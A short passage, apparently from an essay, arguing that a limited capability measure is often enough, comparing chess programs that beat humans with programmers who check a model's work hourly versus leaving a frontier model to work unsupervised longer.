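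For many uses the limited measure is the right one. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program is no use to someone who only wants to win against people. But when two programs play each other, the stronger one can keep winning. Similarly, a programmer who checks a model's work every hour will notice less and less difference between a good laptop model and a frontier model. A programmer who wants to leave a model alone for as long as possible may keep finding the frontier model worth paying for.
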